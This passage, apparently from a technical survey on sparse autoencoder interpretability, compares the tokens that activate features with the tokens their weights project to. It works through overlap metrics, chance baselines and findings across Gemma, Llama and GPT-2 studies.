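$$J = \frac{|P \cap Q|}{|P \cup Q|}$$

The invented feature has 7 distinct peak tokens and 20 projected tokens, with 3 tokens in both lists. The union has 24 tokens, so the Jaccard index is 3/24, or 0.125. Every token that appears in only one list lowers the index, including projected tokens that the feature never fires on. This is useful for testing whether the lists are interchangeable, but it penalizes features that fire on a single word. If all 45 peak tokens were " have", the input score would be 1 and the Jaccard index only 1/20.

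The index works better when the lists have the same length. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) uses it to compare two kinds of weight vector in GPT-2, the "keys" that determine when a feed-forward neuron activates and the "values" that the neuron adds to the residual stream. The paper projects both onto the vocabulary and takes the top 100 tokens of each, so a perfect match would score 1. For lists of equal length, the Jaccard index and the set overlap give the same information, because $J = O_k/(2 - O_k)$. For example, an overlap of 0.5 corresponds to a Jaccard index of 0.33.

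### Giving more weight to the top of the lists

The top of each list is usually the most informative part. A top-1 match compares only the first entries, scoring 1 if the highest projected token is also the highest peak token and 0 otherwise. Cho and colleagues use this measure, taking the token with the strongest activation as the peak. Its average over many features is easy to interpret because it is a percentage. For one feature, however, the score depends on a single activation. The invented feature scores 1 if its strongest activation is on " have" and 0 if it is on one of the four stray words.

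Rank-biased overlap is a compromise between looking only at the first token and treating all 20 alike. Researchers mostly use it to compare the results of search engines. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, define it, the calculation starts from the agreement $A_d$, which is the set overlap of the top $d$ items, and averages it over all depths with weights that shrink as $d$ grows:

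$$\text{RBO} = \frac{1-p}{p} \sum_{d=1}^{\infty} A_d\, p^d$$

The persistence $p$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller value puts more weight on the top ranks. The first ten depths have 65% of the weight when $p = 0.9$ and nearly all of it when $p = 0.5$.

For the invented feature, the agreement is 1 at depths 1 and 2, because both lists begin with " have" and " has". It drops to 0.67 at depth 3, where the projected list has "have" without a space, and is 0.6 at depth 5, where " had" appears. There are only seven peak tokens. Counting the missing ranks after that as mismatches gives a score of 0.48 with persistence $p = 0.9$ and 0.90 with $p = 0.5$. Researchers usually report an estimate that instead assumes agreement stays the same past the end of the shorter list, which gives 0.58 with $p = 0.9$. The reported result therefore has to include the persistence and the treatment of the missing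 ranks.

Ties also complicate the score. The four stray words each occur once, so they share ranks 4 to 7. Breaking ties at random adds noise, while breaking them by a fixed rule, such as the token's number in the vocabulary, can inflate the score because items tied in both lists end up in the same order. Corsi and Urbano compared these two methods and found that the scores differed by more than normal rounding in 10% of cases for rankings from a search-engine competition, and in 66% for synthetic rankings designed to have ties.

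They describe three ways to handle ties explicitly. The original approach gives all tied items the top rank of their group and adjusts the agreement to

$$A_d = \frac{2X_d}{|S_d| + |L_d|}$$

where $X_d$ is the number of shared items and $S_d$ and $L_d$ are the items at or above depth $d$ in each list. At depth 4, the invented feature's peak list then has seven items instead of four, and the agreement falls from 0.5 to 4/11, or 0.36.

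The second approach averages over every possible order of the tied items. If a tied group occupies ranks $t$ to $b$, then at depth $d$ each of its items counts as a fraction $(d-t+1)/(b-t+1)$ of an item. For the stray words at depth 5, this fraction is 2/4. None of these words is among the projected tokens, so their order does not affect the score, which stays at 0.48. The third approach corrects for the information that the ties remove, and suits cases where neither list is the reference for the other.

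Averaging seems the best choice here, because tied counts in a sample of 45 texts show only that the sample is too small to rank the words, not that the feature treats them equally. Ranking the peak tokens by activation instead of count would avoid most ties, but a word that appeared once with a strong activation would then outrank one that appeared 30 times.

### What counts as the same token

So far, a match has required exactly the same token. A looser rule might ignore capitals and leading spaces, merge inflected forms such as "have" and "had", or merge translations. Liu and Deng define a "string overlap" that measures how repetitive a single list is. They remove punctuation and capitals from the top tokens, count the distinct strings that remain, and subtract their share of the list from 1. The 20 projected tokens of the "have" feature reduce to 11 distinct strings, so the string overlap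 is 1 − 11/20 = 0.45.

Merging changes the length of the lists as well as the number of matches. For the invented feature it has these effects:

| Rule for a match | Distinct peak tokens | Distinct projected tokens | Shared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token | 7 | 20 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Ignore capitals and leading spaces | 7 | 11 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Also merge inflected forms | 5 | 7 | 1 | 0.09 |
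| Also merge translations | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.14 |

The Jaccard index goes up, then down, then up again, though each rule is looser than the one before. Merging "have", "has" and "had" lowers it, because three matches become one while the four stray words still count as mismatches. The input score stays at 41/45 under every rule. A looser rule can raise the input score but can't lower it, because a peak token that had a match still has one.

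The right rule for matching tokens depends on the claim. If the claim is that a feature stands for the verb "have", it makes sense to ignore capitals, spaces and inflection. If the claim is about the model's next token, exact matching is better, because " have" and "Have" fit different places in a sentence. Merging translations helps with features that respond to a word in several languages, but it needs a dictionary or a multilingual model, which will make mistakes. The analyst has to use the same rule for the chance baseline, since a looser rule also produces more accidental matches.

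### Similarity in embedding space

A different approach drops matching and measures how close the tokens are in the model's embedding space. This gives partial credit to pairs such as "doctor" and "physician", which every rule based on spelling would miss. One version finds the most similar projected token for each peak token and averages the cosine similarities:

$$E = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{q \in T} \max_{p \in P}\, \cos(u_q, u_p)$$

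where $u_t$ is the embedding of token $t$. Each of the invented feature's 41 exact matches contributes 1. If the four stray words have a best similarity of 0.2 each, the total is 41.8/45, or 0.93. The analyst could also average over all pairs, as Liu and Deng do within a single list to check whether its tokens are related, but that gives a lower number even for good matches, because "have" is not very close to every token in the projected list.

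Cho and colleagues take the cosine between the decoder direction and the embedding of the feature's top activating token, instead of using the projected list. This cosine averaged 0.67 for features that respond to a single word.

In a model with tied embeddings, these measures are partly circular. The decoder direction $d$ selects the projected tokens, and if the feature detects the current word, the encoder direction selects the peak tokens from the same embeddings. Liu and Deng found that the two directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 in the Gemma-2-9B autoencoders, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The two lists therefore tend to contain tokens with similar embeddings.

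The size of this effect follows from geometry. Write $c_p$ and $c_q$ for the cosines of a projected token and a peak token with $d$, and $r_p$ and $r_q$ for the parts of their vectors at right angles to $d$. Then

$$\cos(u_p, u_q) = c_p c_q + \sqrt{(1-c_p^2)(1-c_q^2)}\;\cos(r_p, r_q)$$

If both tokens have a cosine of 0.67 with $d$, the first term is 0.45. The pair would look fairly similar even if the tokens had nothing in common apart from the direction that selected them. Embeddings from a separate model avoid this problem, because the feature's weights did not select the tokens in that space. The circularity is weaker in an untied model such as Llama-3.1-8B, where Liu and Deng found that the encoder and decoder directions are also much less alike.

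Subtracting the average embedding first removes the part that all tokens share. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* reports that a similar subtraction made its projections easier to interpret.

### The highest score the lists allow

A low score can come from the lengths of the lists and not from disagreement. If one list has $a$ distinct tokens and the other has $b$, with $a \le b$, the Jaccard index is highest when the longer list contains the whole of the shorter one. It is then $a/b$. The invented feature can reach at most 7/20, or 0.35, so its score of 0.125 is about a third of the maximum. The limits for the measures that use exact matching are:

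| Measure | Invented feature | Highest possible with 7 peak and 20 projected tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.91 | 1 |
| Share of distinct peak tokens | 0.43 | 1 |
| Set overlap at 20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Jaccard index | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| Top-1 match | 1 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap, $p = 0.9$, missing ranks as mismatches | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The input score is also limited when a feature has more than 20 different peak tokens, because the 20 projected tokens can match at most 20 of them. A feature with 45 different peak tokens can't score above 20/45, or 0.44, and one with 100 can't score above 0.2. Features that respond to a topic or a phrase often have this many different peak tokens, so their input scores would be low even if every projected token matched. Dividing each score by its maximum makes features with lists of different lengths easier to compare, but a feature with one distinct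 peak token then scores either 0 or 1 on the Jaccard index, so the analyst should still report the list lengths.

### The score that chance would give

The simplest baseline assumes that both lists are random draws from the vocabulary. If they have $a$ and $b$ distinct tokens and the vocabulary has $V$, the expected number in common is

$$\frac{ab}{V} = \frac{20 \times 20}{256{,}128} \approx 0.0016$$

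for two lists of 20 tokens in Gemma 2. About one pair in 640 would share a token. The expected input score is even smaller, at 20/256,128 or about 0.00008, however many peak tokens there are. Arad and colleagues sampled 2,600 features from Gemma-2-2B. If the lists were random, only about four of those features would have any match at all.

This baseline is too easy to beat. It treats every token as equally likely, but peak tokens come from real text, where a few common words and punctuation marks make up much of the text. Many of Gemma's tokens come from other languages and hardly ever occur in an English corpus, so they are rarely peak tokens there. Projected lists aren't random, since some tokens appear in many of them. A feature can therefore beat the random baseline just because commas are common, even if there is no specific link between its weights and its activations.

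A better baseline keeps the real lists but breaks the pairing. The analyst takes the projected tokens of one feature and scores them against the peak tokens of other features from the same layer. For feature $i$ in a layer of $N$ features, the average is

$$B_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \ne i} S_{\text{in}}(P_i, T_j) = \sum_{t \in P_i} \bar{q}(t)$$

where $\bar{q}(t)$ is token $t$'s average share of the peak tokens of the other features. The second form makes the calculation cheap. The analyst works out each token's average share once for the layer, then adds up the shares of the 20 tokens in the feature's list.

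Suppose commas make up 4% of the peak tokens in a layer. Any feature with a comma in its projected list then has a baseline of at least 0.04, about 500 times the random baseline. If such a feature has an input score of 0.05, that is hardly better than other features' peak tokens would score against the same list. If " have", " has" and " had" together make up 0.5% of the peak tokens, the invented feature's baseline is about 0.005, and its score of 0.91 is clearly specific to it.

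If the mismatched pairs came from other layers, a gap between them and the real pairs could reflect the difference in depth, because token lists change from layer to layer. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* shuffles keys and values within each layer for its Jaccard comparison, and finds that matching pairs share far more tokens than shuffled ones. In another experiment, it measures how much of a hidden state's top-token list the most active weight vectors together cover, and uses a randomly drawn hidden state as the baseline.

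The scores from mismatched pairs also show how unusual a single feature's score is. The analyst counts how many other features' peak tokens score at least as high against the same projected list, adds one for the feature itself, and divides by $N$. If three other features in a layer of 16,384 match the "have" list as well as its own feature does, the result is 4/16,384, or about 0.0002. Those three are probably also features for forms of "have", since large autoencoders often divide a concept among several features, and they are worth inspecting by hand.

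Mismatched pairs can't correct for the effect of tied embeddings. A feature that responds only to the current word will have that word in both lists, so it will score well above this baseline.

A cutoff, like an average, should be compared with what chance would give. To find single-word features, Cho and colleagues require a "gap ratio" of at least 0.3, meaning that the second-strongest activation in the top 20 is at least 30% below the strongest. They call this cutoff conservative because it is well below 0.77, the 99th percentile of the gap ratio in their simulation of random activations. But a cutoff below the 99th percentile lets through more than 1% of random cases. The gap ratio alone is therefore a weak filter, and the other two requirements, that one word fills most of the top 20 and that it is a complete word, must rule out many of the random cases.

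### Comparing with the next token

All these measures compare the projected tokens with the token on which the feature fires. Since the decoder direction affects the prediction for the next position, an alternative is to compare the projected tokens with the token that follows each peak:

$$S_{\text{next}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_{+1} : t \in \ell\}|}{|T_{+1}|}$$

where $T_{+1}$ contains the token after each peak, repeats included. Suppose " been" follows 12 of the invented feature's 45 peak tokens, as in "have been", and none of the other words that follow is in the projected list. The next-token score is 12/45, or 0.27, compared with an input score of 0.91. The "general" feature on Neuronpedia, whose two lists share no tokens, would have a next-token score above 0 if any of its top texts continued with "relativity". This variant could also help with the "hair" feature, because it would show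 whether the feature fires just before the word "hair".

Next-token scores are usually lower than input scores could be, because text is hard to predict. Even if a feature reliably detected contexts in which "relativity" was likely, many of the texts it fires on would continue with something else. An analyst can reduce this problem by adding up the probability the model gives to the projected tokens after each peak, instead of checking only the token that came next. The baseline works as before, with next tokens from other features in the layer.

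The comparison is older than sparse autoencoders for language models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied it to the 65,536 neurons in the feed-forward blocks of a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text. Each neuron has a key, which detects input patterns much as an encoder direction does, and a value, which it adds to the output, much like a decoder direction. They projected each value onto the vocabulary, took the top token, and compared it with the token that followed the training text that activated the key most strongly. The agreement rate is the share of neurons for which the two tokens matched.

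The agreement rate was close to zero in layers 1 to 10, then rose quickly from layer 11 to a maximum of 3.5%. Geva and colleagues compared this with 0.0004%, the rate for a random guess from a vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens, so the maximum was almost 9,000 times the chance rate. This baseline is again easy to beat, because some words are very common. If "the" makes up 5% of the words in the text, a neuron that always promoted "the" would agree 5% of the time. Word frequency does not explain the increase with depth as easily, because every layer processes the same text. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers may not work in the same space as the output embeddings, in which case projecting their values would not give meaningful predictions.

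The agreement rate uses one token from the weights and one text from the activations, so it can miss neurons whose predicted token follows most of their top texts but not the first one. The researchers therefore took the 100 values that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and checked each against its key's top 50 texts. For 46 of them, at least one text continued with the predicted token. The share of matching texts varied widely. One neuron in layer 15 promoted "part", and 92% of its top texts continued with that word, in phrases like "owing in large part". Another in layer 12 promoted "jail", but only 4% of its top texts (two of 50) continued with it.

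## What measurements of token overlap have found

Two studies have most directly measured overlap on sparse autoencoder features. Arad and colleagues computed the input score in every layer of two Gemma 2 models and found that it was high in the first half of the layers and close to zero in the last third. Cho and colleagues computed the top-1 match and found that 89% of features that respond to a single word have the same token at the top of both lists, compared with 12% of other features.

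### How the input score changes with depth

Arad and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each layer of two models, for a total of 2,600 from Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 from Gemma-2-9B. The features come from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2.

Both models show the same pattern across layers. Features tend to have high input scores in the first half of the network, roughly layers 0 to 12 of the smaller model and 0 to 20 of the larger one. Input scores are near zero from about layer 17 in the smaller model and layer 28 in the larger one. Output scores, which measure how much amplifying a feature promotes its projected tokens, become high only in the last third of the network. Between the first half and the last third, both scores are low.

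The results are plotted as a curve of each layer's median score, with a shaded band from the 25th to the 75th percentile. A median near zero means that at least half of the sampled features scored near zero, but the others could have scored much higher. For example, 20 of the 100 features in a layer could match perfectly and score 1 while the other 80 score 0. The median and both edges of the band would then be 0, although the mean would be 0.2.

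Some features in the last third of the model do score highly. In Gemma-2-2B, feature 15607 in layer 17 ("long"), feature 6820 in layer 18 ("contact") and feature 448 in layer 20 ("mission") all have an input score of 0.867. Arad and colleagues picked them as examples of features with high input and output scores, so they don't show how common high input scores are at these depths. Other features at similar depths score close to 0, although their projected tokens have a clear theme. For example, feature 10204 in layer 19 has an input score of 0, and its top tokens are "crime", "corruption", "violence", "fraud" and "crimes".

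The medians are also fairly uncertain because each is based on 100 features. A 95% confidence interval for a layer's true median runs from about the 40th to the 61st ranked score, and those two scores can be far apart if most features score either very high or very low. Small differences between neighbouring layers therefore mean little. The drop from the first half to the last third is much more convincing because it spans many layers and appears in both models.

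Some of the highest scores are in the first two layers. Feature 4413 in layer 1 has an input score of 0.844. It fires on "cleared" and "clearing", and its top projected tokens include "cleared" and "clearance". Researchers often worry that the logit lens gives meaningless results this early in a model, and Arad and colleagues cite such scores as evidence against that. However, Gemma 2's tied embeddings may produce much of this agreement. Arad and colleagues also don't report a chance baseline for the input score, which matters most for features that fire on common words. Feature 725 in layer 0, for example, scores 0.822. It fires on "He" and "She", and its top projected tokens include " she", " It" and " we". Pronouns are so frequent that they probably appear among the peak tokens of many other features too. Scoring the feature's list against those features' peak tokens, as described in the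 previous section, would show how much of the 0.822 is specific to it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) noticed a similar change with depth in *From Input to Output*, which examined 250 features of Gemma-2-2B, 50 each from layers 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24. In shallow layers, the projected tokens often resembled the tokens that activated the feature. In deeper layers, they were closer to the tokens that the model favoured when the researchers amplified the feature. The researchers noticed this while comparing written descriptions, and they give no figure for token overlap.

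The input score falls with depth, whereas the agreement rate that Geva and colleagues measured for feed-forward neurons rises. The input score uses the token on which a feature fires, and the agreement rate uses the next token. Both trends would make sense if early units mostly register the current word and late ones mostly help predict the next one. This evidence is indirect because the studies used different models and different kinds of units, and neither computed both scores on the same features.

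### Features that respond to a single word

Cho and colleagues began by looking for features that respond to one word, because it is clear what the right token is for such a feature. They call these single-token features and identify them from the 20 strongest activations, using three criteria. The first is the gap ratio from the previous section, which must be at least 0.3. A feature whose two strongest activations are 10 and 6 has a gap ratio of 0.4 and passes. The second criterion is lexical purity, the share of the 20 places that the most frequent word fills:

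$$\text{purity} = \max_t \frac{|\{i : t_i = t\}|}{20}$$

Here $t_i$ is the token in place $i$, and different forms of a word count as the same word. Purity must be at least 0.6, so one word must fill at least 12 of the 20 places. The top token must also be a complete word. One feature that passes has "follow" as its top token, and its other strong activations are on "Follow", "follows", "followed" and "following".

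These criteria also exclude features that most people would say respond to one word. The gap ratio compares the two highest values, whatever tokens they are on, so a feature that fires equally strongly on "Primary" and "primary" has a gap ratio of 0 and fails. The single-token features are therefore a clear-cut subset, and the group that Cho and colleagues compare them with probably includes some ordinary word detectors.

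In GPT-2 small, 364 of the 294,912 features (0.12%) met all three criteria. The paper gives the share as 1.48% because it divides the count for all twelve layers by the number of features in one layer. Layer 0 has 331 of the 364 (91%), which is 1.35% of that layer's features. The other eleven layers have 33 between them.

Cho and colleagues found a top-1 match for 89% of single-token features and 12% of the others. They identified the single-token features using only activations, and the projection uses only weights, so the selection method doesn't guarantee the high match rate. The figures appear to come from GPT-2 small, the model in which they identified single-token features from activations.

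The 12% match rate is the better guide to an ordinary feature because single-token features are so rare. Even in layer 0, where they are most common, the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of features in each group, is about 13%. The rate could be different in deeper layers. Cho and colleagues compare single-token features with the remaining features at the same layer, and most single-token features are in layer 0, so the 12% may mostly describe that layer.

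This seems to conflict with the high input scores that Arad and colleagues found in early layers, partly because the top-1 match is much stricter than the input score. Feature 14772 in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the letters "in" at the end of words such as "elastin" and "fibrillin". Its five highest projected tokens are "inning", "inb", "inl", "IN" and "inare". Its input score is 0.889, so most of its peak tokens must be in the list of 20, but a top-1 match would fail if the strongest activation is on "in".

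The strict test also penalizes features that respond to several words. If a feature fires about equally on "doctor", "nurse" and "physician", small differences between texts determine which word has the strongest activation, and the projection may rank a different one first. The feature then counts as a mismatch, just like one whose two lists have nothing in common. The 12% therefore underestimates how often the lists are related.

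A softer comparison, the cosine between the decoder direction and the embedding of the top activating token, supports this. The cosine averaged 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for the others. Squaring these values gives the share of the decoder direction's squared length that lies along the token's embedding, about 45% for single-token features and 15% for the others. An ordinary feature can thus point partly toward its top activating token while other tokens score higher in the projection.

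The 0.39 is hard to judge because the paper doesn't report a baseline, such as the same calculation with the top tokens of other features. Token embeddings have a component in common, so a decoder direction can have a positive cosine with tokens unrelated to the feature. The paper also reports that the alignment decreases in deeper layers, as the input score does in Gemma 2.

### Whether features fire on the tokens that their weights suggest

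The measurements so far compare a feature's list of tokens from the weights with its list from the activations. Another approach is to choose a token from the weights, then run the model to see whether the feature fires on it. Cho and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B, where their activation-based criteria had found almost no single-token features.

One study computed the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and every row of the model's embedding matrix, and took the closest token as the feature's predicted token. It kept only features whose cosine with that token was above 0.2 and whose gap between the two highest cosines was above the 99th percentile for their layer. It also excluded features whose predicted token was whitespace or a special marker. This left 2,872 of about a million features. Of those 2,872, 60% were in the first six of 32 layers, and all fired on their predicted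 token at least once in 4,096 sequences of text.

The 100% result is weaker than it sounds. The paper's ablation experiments use about 524,000 tokens, in sequences of 128. If the predicted token occurs 100 times among them, a feature that fires on a random 1% of all tokens has a 63% chance of firing on it at least once. For a feature that fires on 5% of tokens, the chance is over 99%. A feature can pass even if it misses 99 of the 100 occurrences and fires mostly on other tokens.

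The count may also leave out the features most likely to fail. The ablation experiments excluded features active at fewer than five positions, and the number of Llama features left was also 2,872. If the researchers applied this filter before the check, the check did not include features that rarely or never fired.

The test would be more informative if it also measured the share of the predicted token's occurrences on which the feature fires and the share of the feature's activations that fall on that token. A feature that stands for "Paris" should score high on both, while one that fires on all city names would score high on the first and low on the second.

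The predicted tokens also came from Llama's embedding matrix, which is separate from its unembedding matrix, so they are not projected tokens in the sense used so far. The test shows that decoder directions very close to a word's input embedding tend to belong to features that can fire on that word. It doesn't show whether the tokens a Llama feature promotes are the ones that activate it.

*Circuit Insights* reports a related check on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to compute a feed-forward block's output from its input. The method projects the feature's encoder direction, instead of its decoder direction, onto the embedding matrix and keeps tokens whose scores are at least 4 or 4.5 standard deviations from the mean, depending on the model. It adds tokens that describe strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model on each candidate token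 alone and keeps only those that activate the feature.

Some features kept no tokens. The share of features with a validated token list was 58.8% in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. This share fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama but not in GPT-2. The paper suggests this may be due to how Gemma and Llama encode token positions.

A feature's encoder projection can miss token overlap that shows up in the earlier features feeding into it. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of the Gemma transcoders fires on forms of "all", but the highest tokens in its encoder projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. Much of its input comes from a layer 18 feature whose highest tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL".

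In Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with validated tokens partly recovers in later layers, while input scores stay near zero. These results come from two studies that used different kinds of feature, but they are what one would expect if many late features still fire on particular words and promote different ones. In that case, the encoder would match the words that activate the feature, while the decoder's projected tokens would mostly be the words the feature promotes.

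Testing tokens in isolation can miss features that respond to specific tokens only in context. Liu and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in its vocabulary, preceded only by the beginning-of-text marker. Feature 3450 in layer 18 fired on none of them. When they put "Despite" before each token, the feature fired on 39, including "soundness", "flawless" and "manageable".

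The same method can also find tokens that a collection of texts misses. In Neuronpedia's 45 example texts for feature 1830 in layer 18, the feature activates mostly on "the". When Liu and colleagues tested single tokens, 22 activated the feature, and none of these appeared in the 45 texts. The strongest were "InThe" and "inthe", and others included "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", Italian forms of "in the". An input score based on the example texts would depend almost entirely on whether "the" was among the projected tokens, but "the" would not affect the score if the peak tokens came from the vocabulary scan.

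### Comparing the results

The table puts the main results together, along with the earlier result for feed-forward neurons.

| Study | Features | Tokens from the weights | Test against activations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arad and colleagues | Random autoencoder features, Gemma-2-2B and 9B | Top 20 projected tokens | Share of peak tokens in the list | High in the first half of layers, near 0 in the last third |
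| Cho and colleagues | Single-token features, GPT-2 small | Top projected token | Same as the token with the strongest activation | 89% of features |
| Cho and colleagues | Other features, GPT-2 small | Top projected token | Same as the token with the strongest activation | 12% of features |
| Cho and colleagues | 2,872 features chosen by weights, Llama-3.1-8B | Token with the embedding closest to the decoder direction | Fires on it at least once | 100% of features |
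| *Circuit Insights* | Transcoder features, three models | Outliers from the encoder direction and earlier features | Fires on a token by itself | 58.8% (GPT-2 small), 32.7% (Gemma-2-2B), 25.4% (Llama-3.2-1B) |
| Geva and colleagues | Feed-forward neurons, 16-layer model | Top projected token | Same as the token that follows the top text | Near 0 in layers 1 to 10, at most 3.5% later |

The numbers in the last column measure different things, so ranking them would be misleading. An input score is a share of one feature's peak tokens, while the top-1 match is a share of features. If every feature in a layer had half its peak tokens among its projected tokens, the median input score would be 0.5, but the top-1 match could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on which tokens ranked first.

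The choice of features makes an equally large difference. Arad and colleagues sampled at random, though only among features with enough example texts. The 89% figure covers only about one feature in 810, and the 100% figure covers features that Cho and colleagues had selected for pointing strongly at one token. Neither figure is representative of autoencoder features in general, because both come from the cases where agreement was most likely.

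Liu and colleagues also report an "Input score" and an "Output score", but theirs measure how well written descriptions of a feature predict its activations and effects. Their input score of 91.4% for 100 Gemma features is therefore not evidence of token overlap and doesn't contradict the near-zero scores that Arad and colleagues found in late layers.

The measurements also leave out many models and autoencoders. Arad and colleagues note that they studied only Gemma 2 and only the residual stream, so their layer profile may not hold for features of attention or feed-forward layers. None of these studies reports how often projected tokens match peak tokens in a model with separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Cho and colleagues found large differences between families of autoencoders, even on the same model, which is another reason not to assume that the Gemma results apply elsewhere.

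Extending the input score to Llama-3.1-8B should take little compute, because Neuronpedia already hosts activation data for the model's features. Arad and colleagues say that the score takes negligible time to compute once the activations are available. Low scores in Llama's early layers would suggest that the high scores in Gemma 2 come largely from its tied embeddings.

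## Comparing written descriptions instead of tokens

The tokens a feature fires on and the tokens it promotes can have nothing in common and still make sense together. The "general" feature on Neuronpedia (feature 5635 in layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, from an autoencoder trained on a feed-forward block) fires most strongly on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". Its top projected tokens include "week", "weekend", "day", "month" and "year". The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, which accompanies the paper by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, interprets the feature as firing on events and promoting the time words that go with them, as in "election year" and "inauguration day".

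Some researchers therefore turn each kind of evidence into a sentence and compare the sentences. This can pick up relations that token matching misses, but it relies on a language model to write the descriptions and often another to judge them, and both can make mistakes.

### Three ways to write a description

Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 40 features per layer from each autoencoder. This gave them 4,160 features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small, some from the residual stream and some from feed-forward blocks. They also sampled 2,560 ordinary neurons from the instruction-tuned version of Llama. GPT-4o mini described each feature in three ways, each based on different evidence.

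For the activation-based description, it received the texts that activate the feature most strongly. Most of these descriptions were existing labels from Neuronpedia. The researchers also wrote their own for 1,080 features to check that the two sets were comparable.

For the projection-based description, the researchers gave GPT-4o mini the tokens with the highest and lowest scores in the vocabulary projection. For the third description, they ran 32 random prompts through the model, then ran them again with the feature's activation fixed at a high value. They gave GPT-4o mini the 20 tokens whose logits rose most on average and the 20 whose logits fell most. Unlike the projection, this amplification method includes effects that pass through later layers.

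They also combined the methods, either by giving GPT-4o mini all the raw evidence at once or by joining the three finished descriptions.

### Testing a description against inputs and outputs

The input test checks whether a description predicts what activates the feature. Gemini 1.5 Pro uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. The researchers record the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The description passes if the average of these values is higher for the first five sentences than for the unrelated five.

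The output test checks whether the description predicts what the feature does to the model's writing. The model continues three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", while the researchers hold the feature at two raised and two lowered values, which gives 12 short texts. They make two more sets of 12 the same way with two random features, and GPT-4o mini has to pick the set that fits the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

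The two tests measure agreement only indirectly, since neither compares two descriptions with each other. When a projection-based description passes the input test, a description derived from the weights has predicted the activations. The table gives the pass rates in percent, with the input test before the slash and the output test after it. The 95% margins are between 1.4 and 2.9 points.

| Features | Activations | Projection | Amplification | All evidence at once | Descriptions joined |
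|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.1 / 56.5 | 44.7 / 54.9 | 66.6 / 64.9 | 57.7 / 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, feed-forward | 50.4 / 35.1 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 31.6 / 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream | 30.3 / 71.8 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 28.5 / 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, feed-forward | 56.4 / 49.6 | 20.2 / 48.2 | 25.4 / 53.1 | 62.7 / 51.6 | 39.1 / 55.5 |
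| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 44.4 / 44.1 | 23.7 / 42.8 | 25.4 / 43.4 | 60.4 / 47.2 | 42.4 / 46.9 |
| GPT-2 small, feed-forward | 39.7 / 34.0 | 6.3 / 38.3 | 6.1 / 36.5 | 50.2 / 37.1 | 24.4 / 37.2 |

On the input test, activation-based descriptions beat projection-based ones in all six groups. The gap is 36 points in Llama's feed-forward blocks but only 6.5 in Gemma's residual stream, where the weights predict the activating text almost as well as the activations do. Tied embeddings can't fully explain the small gap in Gemma, because GPT-2 has them too and its gap in the residual stream is 21 points.

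Gur-Arieh and colleagues report the opposite pattern on the output test, but the table shows it less consistently. Projection-based descriptions beat the activation-based ones in three groups and lose to them in three, with clearly better results in Gemma's residual stream and clearly worse results in Llama's. The amplification method beats the activation-based descriptions in five groups, often by a small margin. For the features from GPT-2's feed-forward blocks, every method scores within a few points of guessing, so the test provides little information about those features.

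Combining the evidence helps on both tests, though no single combination is always best. Giving GPT-4o mini all the evidence at once produced the best input score in the table for every group. Joining the finished descriptions gave a better output score than any single method in five groups, but usually a worse input score than the activation-based description alone. In Gemma's residual stream, the input score rose by 10 points when GPT-4o mini also received the tokens from the projection and the amplification, a larger gain than we would expect if the weights and the activations held the same information. Some of the gain could also come from longer descriptions, which give Gemini more chances to write a sentence that activates the feature.

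Six graduate students rated the descriptions of 100 Gemma features. Their ratings broadly matched the automatic test, but they rated the projection-based descriptions somewhat lower on outputs. The researchers think this is because people find it hard to notice small changes across many texts.

### How the two descriptions relate

In the paper's opening example, a feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war. Explaining the feature requires both facts, which together suggest that it promotes "war" in business and social contexts, as in "trade war", "bidding war" and "culture war".

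To find out how common such cases are, the researchers manually compared the activation-based and projection-based descriptions of 100 Gemma features, using only descriptions that passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that could combine into one meaning, as with the elections and time words. For another 23%, the projection gave a more general concept than the activations. One such feature fired on text about bird species and wildlife, while its projection-based description was about birdwatching. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. With only 100 features, the 41% figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points.

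Liu and colleagues did a similar analysis with 215 Gemma-2-2B features whose input and output descriptions had both passed their tests. They used a language model to help classify the pairs and reviewed the results themselves. The two descriptions expressed the same core concept for 29.3% of features. For 63.7%, they expressed different concepts with a plausible link, which the researchers call a shift. One such feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as "Malibu" and "Kauai". The other 7.0% had no established link. One of these responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

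In both studies, most pairs of descriptions differ, but only a small minority seem unrelated. The size of that minority depends on how loose a link the reader accepts. Liu and colleagues classify a feature that responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel" as a shift, reasoning that isolation evokes negative feelings. A stricter reader might see no link. Liu and colleagues' agent also had up to ten rounds to revise its explanation of the link, which makes it more likely to find one.

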